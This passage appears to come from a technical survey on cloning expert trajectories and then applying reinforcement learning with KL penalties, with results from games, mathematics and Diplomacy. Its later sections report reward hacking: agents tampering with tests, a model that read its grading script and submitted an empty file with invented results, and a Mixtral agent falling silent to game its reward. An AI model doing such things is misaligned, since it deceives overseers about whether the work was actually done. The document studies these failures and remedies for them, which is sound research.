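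A large vision-language model, Qwen3.5-397B, succeeded in only 16% of attempts at these tasks and never completed 29 of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a program to play each game using its internal state. The dinosaur program, for example, calculates when a jump will clear the next cactus. They revised each program until it won at least half its attempts at every task, and the finished programs won 93% of attempts overall. The dataset contains 1,125 successful recordings of about 532 steps each, and Qwen3.5-397B added a written reason and a goal to every step.

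Actions made up 1.4% of the text the learner had to produce, and reasons and goals made up the rest, so cloning these recordings in the usual way would have wasted most of the training signal. Zhou and colleagues average the loss separately over the action, the reason and the goal, then add the three averages so that each counts equally. The learner writes the action first, and during play it stops there.

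Waiting caused a second imbalance, because the expert changed nothing in 93% of steps. A step's weight therefore depends on how far it is from the nearest real action:

$$w_t = \max\{w_{\min},\ \gamma^{\,i},\ \gamma^{\,m-i}\},$$

where $i$ is the number of steps since the last action, $m - i$ the number until the next one, and $w_{\min}$ a minimum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step just before a jump would have a weight of 0.9, and one ten steps from any action would have 0.35. The last moments of waiting teach timing, which is why discarding waiting steps at random worked much worse.

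| How the learner cloned the recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 23.1% |
| Reason and goal before the action | 33.1% |
| Action first, with the ordinary average over tokens | 26.4% |
| Action first, without the step weights | 36.7% |
| Action first, with both kinds of weighting | 43.3% |

In the next stage, the clone plays and the program labels every state the clone reaches, as in DAgger. One loss raises the probability of the program's action. The other uses GRPO to compare several candidate actions sampled from the clone at the same state, each with a reward of 1 if it has the same effect as the program's action, −0.5 if it is invalid and 0 otherwise. The imitation loss can teach the clone an action it would never have tried, while the GRPO loss also lowers the probability of the specific wrong actions it does try.

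Both losses give more weight to states where a mistake is dangerous. To find these, a simulator takes the opposite of the program's action for $n$ steps and then lets the program take over. If $\sigma$ is the largest $n$ from which the program can still survive, the state's weight is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{\beta}{1+\sigma}.$$

A state that allows no mistakes gets $1+\beta$, and one that allows nine gets $1+\beta/10$. This directly measures each state's recoverability, which few environments outside games would allow.

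The learner was a Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters. Each version played 360 test episodes.

| Training | Success rate | Average progress towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| Cloning | 43.3% | 67.8% |
| Cloning, then imitation in the learner's states | 28.1% | 57.0% |
| Cloning, then the matching reward | 39.4% | 64.7% |
| Cloning, then both, without the danger weights | 40.6% | 68.0% |
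| Cloning, then both | 57.8% | 81.3% |

In one episode of a falling game, the clone slid off a conveyor belt and waited until it landed on spikes. The fully trained agent slid off the same way, then steered in mid-air to a safe ledge.

Surprisingly, every partial version of the last stage ended below the clone it started from. The gap is small enough to be chance for the matching reward alone, but not for imitation alone, where the drop was concentrated in a few games. In the dinosaur game, success fell from 65% to 0 with imitation alone but rose to 90% with both losses. This looks more like unstable training than a weaker version of the same improvement. One possible cause is that Apprentice updates on only the newest stretch of play, whereas DAgger keeps all earlier labels, including those from the expert's own games. The danger weights and the matching reward may have worked partly by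 limiting the damage.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the agent only for agreeing with the program, not for winning, so the results don't show how the agent would compare with a clone trained on game outcomes. In the study's main comparison, the agent beat Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest of four large models, by 39.7 percentage points. This result is easy to misread because the large models had no training on these games. Qwen3.5-397B still won 92.5% of episodes on the fruit-matching puzzle, compared with the agent's 45%.

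### Does mixing beat a good two-stage sequence?

Papers on joint methods usually report that they beat cloning followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these comparisons on mathematics used a faulty baseline, because widely used training software had two bugs. With one common memory-saving setting, the first bug let only the first part of each batch reach the optimiser. The second averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results, so a token in a batch of 100 tokens counted nine times as much as one in a batch of 900. The joint methods ran on different software, which the first and more serious bug didn't affect.

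Fixing both bugs raised a clone's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with joint methods, using the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and the same 46,000 expert solutions.

| Method | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
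| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

A shortened sequence of cloning followed by 50 steps of reinforcement learning, instead of 500, still beat every joint method on mathematics, with less computation. The lead was much larger with Llama 3.1, whose pretraining included less mathematics. There the sequence scored 43.7 and the best joint method scored 21.5. After cloning, Llama began reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60%, while the joint methods began near zero. SRFT kept its lead outside mathematics. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, but the corrected clone beat LUFFY's published mathematics score even without reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain by chance.

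Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, also favour cloning followed by reinforcement learning. Cloning up to 889,000 solutions raised a general Qwen2.5 model's score to 76.9, and reinforcement learning then improved it further. From fitted curves, they estimate that longer training would take LUFFY no higher than 72.7 and reinforcement learning alone no higher than 74.3. LUFFY trained on a subset of 37,000 problems, so the approaches also differed in the amount of expert data, although they report that the joint methods did worse on the full set. LUFFY and Prefix-RFT improved faster at first, reaching about 71.5 before cloning caught up.

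The joint methods were also sensitive to the starting model. Of the methods tested, HPT did best on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, but it did worse than plain GRPO on the general Qwen model. Ding and colleagues found SRFT unstable, and Yan and colleagues reported that it constantly collapsed. Both teams used an implementation from HPT's developers, so the problem may be in that code rather than in SRFT.

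Some evidence, however, favours mixing imitation with reinforcement learning over training in sequence. Zhu and colleagues report that DYPO beat sequential training by an average of 4.8% on complex reasoning and 13.3% on other kinds of task, but DYPO also learned from a second expert, so mixing alone may not explain the gains. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared unified and staged training at equal computation. Unified training did better at most budgets, and staged training was competitive only at medium budgets on familiar tasks. The data mixed into reinforcement learning in that study came from an earlier, general training stage, so the result may not apply to expert trajectories.

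All of that work concerns models that answer in a single response. The results for multi-turn agents look more favourable to mixing. BEPA reached 32.1%, compared with 14.7% for cloning followed by GRPO. PACT's four-billion-parameter agent averaged 35.8 over three benchmarks, compared with 32.6 for an agent that cloned the same expert trajectories and then trained with MatchTIR, a reinforcement learning method that gives credit to individual steps. But CHORD, which simply adds a cloning loss, scored 28.1, lower than both.

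In both agent studies, however, cloning made the agent worse than it was before any training. The desktop agent's success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.7%, and the tool-using agent's average fell from 25.9 to 22.7. In Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, cloning the final solutions to about 1,000 hard problems, without the expert's full reasoning, also lowered the average, from 24.6% to 16.3%, and later reinforcement learning raised it only to 17.4%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning could not fully restore a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks after cloning had overfitted the model.

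These two-stage sequences were therefore weak baselines, but more careful tuning might not have fixed this, because the desktop learner had only about 1,070 recorded steps to clone, in a style unlike its own. Where cloning works well, as with Limozin and colleagues' 46,000 solutions, cloning followed by reinforcement learning is the better default, because it is simpler and has beaten the joint methods in corrected tests. Joint training has a stronger case when recordings are few or unlike anything the learner would write. The fairest test of BEPA would compare it with an agent that first clones the 88 successes the learner produced with the expert's plans, then trains with GRPO. BEPA's main comparison cloned only the converted expert recordings, so it can't separate the benefit of mixing imitation with reinforcement learning from the benefit of better examples.

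## Keeping the trained policy close to the expert

Reinforcement learning after cloning can make an agent behave very differently from the expert it first copied. A trainer may want to limit this so that the agent still acts in ways its human partners expect, or keeps skills the reward doesn't measure. A limit can also help when the reward is faulty and the agent could score higher by exploiting the fault than by doing the task.

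### The penalty and its solution

The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}).$$

The penalty uses divergence from the clone instead of the expert because a human expert can't supply action probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. Video PreTraining used a penalty of this kind to preserve cloned skills in Minecraft.

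If the agent makes a single choice $y$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, show why by rewriting the objective as $J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. For an agent that acts over many turns, the exponent contains the expected future reward minus future penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the matching identity: any other policy falls short by $\beta$ times its expected KL divergence from the best one, added up over the turns.

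Suppose a programming agent can write an honest solution that passes half the tests and earns 0.5, or tamper with the tests and earn 1. The clone tampers in 0.1% of episodes. The formula multiplies the odds of tampering by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is 148, which raises the probability of tampering to 13%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is 22,026 and the probability is 96%.

The table compares this with a second task that has no exploit. In that task, the clone chooses each of two honest plans equally often, and one plan earns 0.1 more than the other.

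| $\beta$ | Probability of the exploit | Probability of the better honest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 88% |

The penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from improvements, because its effect depends only on how much reward an action earns and how unusual the action is for the clone. A $\beta$ low enough for the agent to reliably choose the better plan also lets the exploit dominate its behaviour. If the expert cheated, the penalty keeps the agent close to whatever cheating the clone copied.

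### Diplomacy: planning near human play

The clearest evidence that staying near human play can help comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players need allies because units can support one another's moves, but only one player can win outright. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can learn an unbeatable strategy by playing against itself. Self-play has no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because the agent may settle on conventions that human allies don't share.

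*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) introduced piKL, a planning method that applies the penalty whenever it chooses a move. It estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each candidate action against the other players' likely moves, then chooses each action with probability roughly proportional to $\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. It repeats this many times for every player and averages the results.

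piKL was tested on a version of Diplomacy without messages, in seven-player games drawn from a mixed pool of eight agents. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The clone scored 7.9%, a planner without the penalty 31.3% and piKL 32.9%, so most of the extra strength came from planning. The penalty did more to make the agent play like people. piKL predicted human moves about 6% more accurately than planning without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, it predicted them as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the clone.

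In chess, adding search that stayed close to a clone of human play made the agent more human-like than the clone alone. A clone of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, but search that was kept much less close to the clone lowered it to 52.4%. Strong players think ahead, and a clone that moves without searching can't fully reproduce this.

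Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the penalty into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, trained with simulated players that stayed close to human play to varying degrees. In real games, it models the other players' moves as fairly human but applies almost no penalty to its own. They tested two versions against other agents and then with 62 people in 200 games, each with one agent and six people.

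| Agent | Training | Score against agents | Score against people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with the penalty | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker penalty | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | learned to beat the clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | self-play starting from the clone, no penalty | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% | 32 |

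DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain its weakness here. Starting from the clone helped little without a penalty, because DNVI moved away from human play during training. The standard errors in the games against people are three to four points, so Diplodocus's lead over DORA is convincing, but its gap with BRBot could be chance.

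Later in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Cicero also negotiates with the other players in English, using a language model trained on 40,408 human games with messages. It predicts what each player will do using a clone that takes the conversation as input, then uses piKL to adjust the prediction towards moves that would benefit that player. The researchers did not rely on the clone alone because it can learn spurious links between messages and moves.

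Cicero checks whether a plan is in its interest, which a pure clone does not do. In one position, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead asked it to abandon two territories as well, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

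Cicero played 40 anonymous online games and had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero also filters its messages and ties them to planned moves, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The experiments without messages isolate it better.

### Keeping skills the reward doesn't measure

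A trainer who wants to preserve general skills should compare the agent with the model before any fine-tuning. Cloning may already have damaged those skills, and a penalty for diverging from the cloned policy can't restore them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty improved the new skill and left the old scores nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills.

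Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that training a model on its own successes changes it as little as possible. Suppose a model solves a task by route A 30% of the time and by route B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. If it is trained only on its successes, it will take route A 75% of the time and route B 25% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. If it instead clones an expert who always takes route B, the divergence is 2.3. Both trained models succeed every time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the perfect policy closest to the starting model, but the proof assumes a convex family of policies, which neural networks don't form.

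They also found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they could calculate the perfect policy closest to the original model, and a network that cloned it forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting if the examples are close to what the learner would already do.

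Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. The source of the data mattered more. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused forgetting when all the answers came from the starting model, but much less when the model generated new ones at the start of each epoch.

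Other work questions whether the KL explanation holds generally. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation is based on only six models, so this is a reason for caution rather than a refutation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proposes a more specific cause of forgetting. In a simplified classifier, SFT on correct examples also fits their style, which can change decisions the model had already learned. The same could happen to language agents, since the expert's wording accounts for much of the loss in cloning, but the analysis covers only single-token answers.

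*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves in a two-part model that SFT on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves the old behaviour. But the comparison is uneven because the target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose abilities within the domain it is being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful attempts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the model on them by SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate had dropped from its earlier peak. The drops were larger with the original order in all six settings. For a Llama model on programming problems, the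 average drop was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

This forgetting happens because the learner's progress determines which problems give a learning signal and which solutions it practises, so it may stop practising what it learned earlier. Mixing old successes back into reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting. The finding doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which measured unrelated skills. All these experiments used short tasks, and none followed an agent through long episodes before and after training.

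### Why closeness to a clone is a weak guarantee

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can fail even if the expert would never misbehave. Cloning keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small by making the clone cover what the expert does, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{clone})$ small. Together they still don't limit $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{expert})$. If the expert never tampers with tests and the clone does so 0.1% of the time, an agent identical to the clone incurs no penalty but has infinite divergence from the expert.

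Adopting a behaviour to which the clone gives probability $p$ costs $\ln(1/p)$, measured in nats, so always tampering costs 6.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues show that for an ideal Bayesian imitator, such costs stay limited however good the expert is:

1. The imitator considers every computable account of how the expert behaves, and halves an account's initial weight for each extra bit needed to describe it.
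2. For every account, there is another that matches it until some event that has never happened before, and from then on maximises reward.
3. Recordings from before the event fit both accounts equally well. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the second account keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.
4. After the event, an agent can maximise reward for the rest of its life at a total cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

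More recordings barely help, because they rule out some events as triggers, but the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly. The argument also requires near-maximal reward to be harmful. That is plausible when an agent can interfere with its own reward, but in the egg game, maximum reward means a clean egg in the microwave.

The theorem's practical importance depends on $\Delta$ and the length of the task. A program that plans for maximum reward probably takes at least hundreds of bits to describe. At 300 bits, the penalty for switching would be 208 nats, or about 10 units of reward at $\beta = 0.05$. An agent that can earn at most 1 unit per episode would gain nothing by switching. But the penalty applies only once, while the benefit can grow with every further turn, so the theorem is most worrying for agents that run for a long time and keep collecting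 rewards.

Simple exploits can require much less divergence from the original model, as an experiment with the language model Mixtral shows. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Cohen and colleagues limited its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the original Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons.

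With 10 nats, the agent still fell silent often, though less consistently. A behaviour that needs 10 nats of divergence would appear in about one in 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. The comparison is loose because Mixtral learned from general text, not from recordings of a trusted teacher. The experiment had only a handful of training runs, and it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. It does support the idea that a trainer should watch the total divergence over an episode, since an average of 0.2 nats per turn adds up to 10 over 50 turns.

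The theorem shows only that a harmful policy with a small penalty exists, and an agent still has to find it. A learner that starts from the clone would tamper with the tests about ten times in 10,000 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce the behaviour. It would probably never find an exploit with a probability of one in a billion by chance, although a more capable agent might work one out by reasoning.

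Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the expert for help. If the true expert is in the set, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the expert. If even one plausible model gives tampering zero probability, the penalty for tampering becomes infinite. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for large models, and an agent that has to ask for help lacks one of the main advantages of cloning.

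### Cheating after cloning and after reinforcement learning

Some agents exploit faulty rewards in practice. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one case, a model read the script that checked its submission, saw that the script never opened the trained model file, and handed in an empty file with invented results. The table shows how often four of the models took a shortcut on the standard tasks and on harder versions.

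| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share a base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on SFT, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The 95% intervals for their standard rates are 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the rest of their later training differed too. Since R1-Zero skipped cloning, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a trainer clones first and then adds rewards, with or without a KL penalty.

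Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 was also trained with it, alongside other training for safety and helpfulness. Cloning isn't always safe either. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on examples of low-stakes cheating went on to cheat in new settings.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) comes closer to testing a remedy directly. It trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the model could replace the test function with one that always passed. Once the model discovered this, cheating reached 49.8% of responses. Adding a regulariser called PPR suppressed the cheating and kept the accuracy gains. The suggested reason is that the model tried the cheat less often, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it.

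Fixing the environment is often more direct. Thaman protected the grading files, hid information the agents didn't need and checked intermediate steps. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs across all the models, while task success barely changed (from 83.2% to 82.8%). In the worked example, if the checker scores tampering 0 instead of 1, the agent tampers less often than the clone at every $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ now makes tampering rarer.
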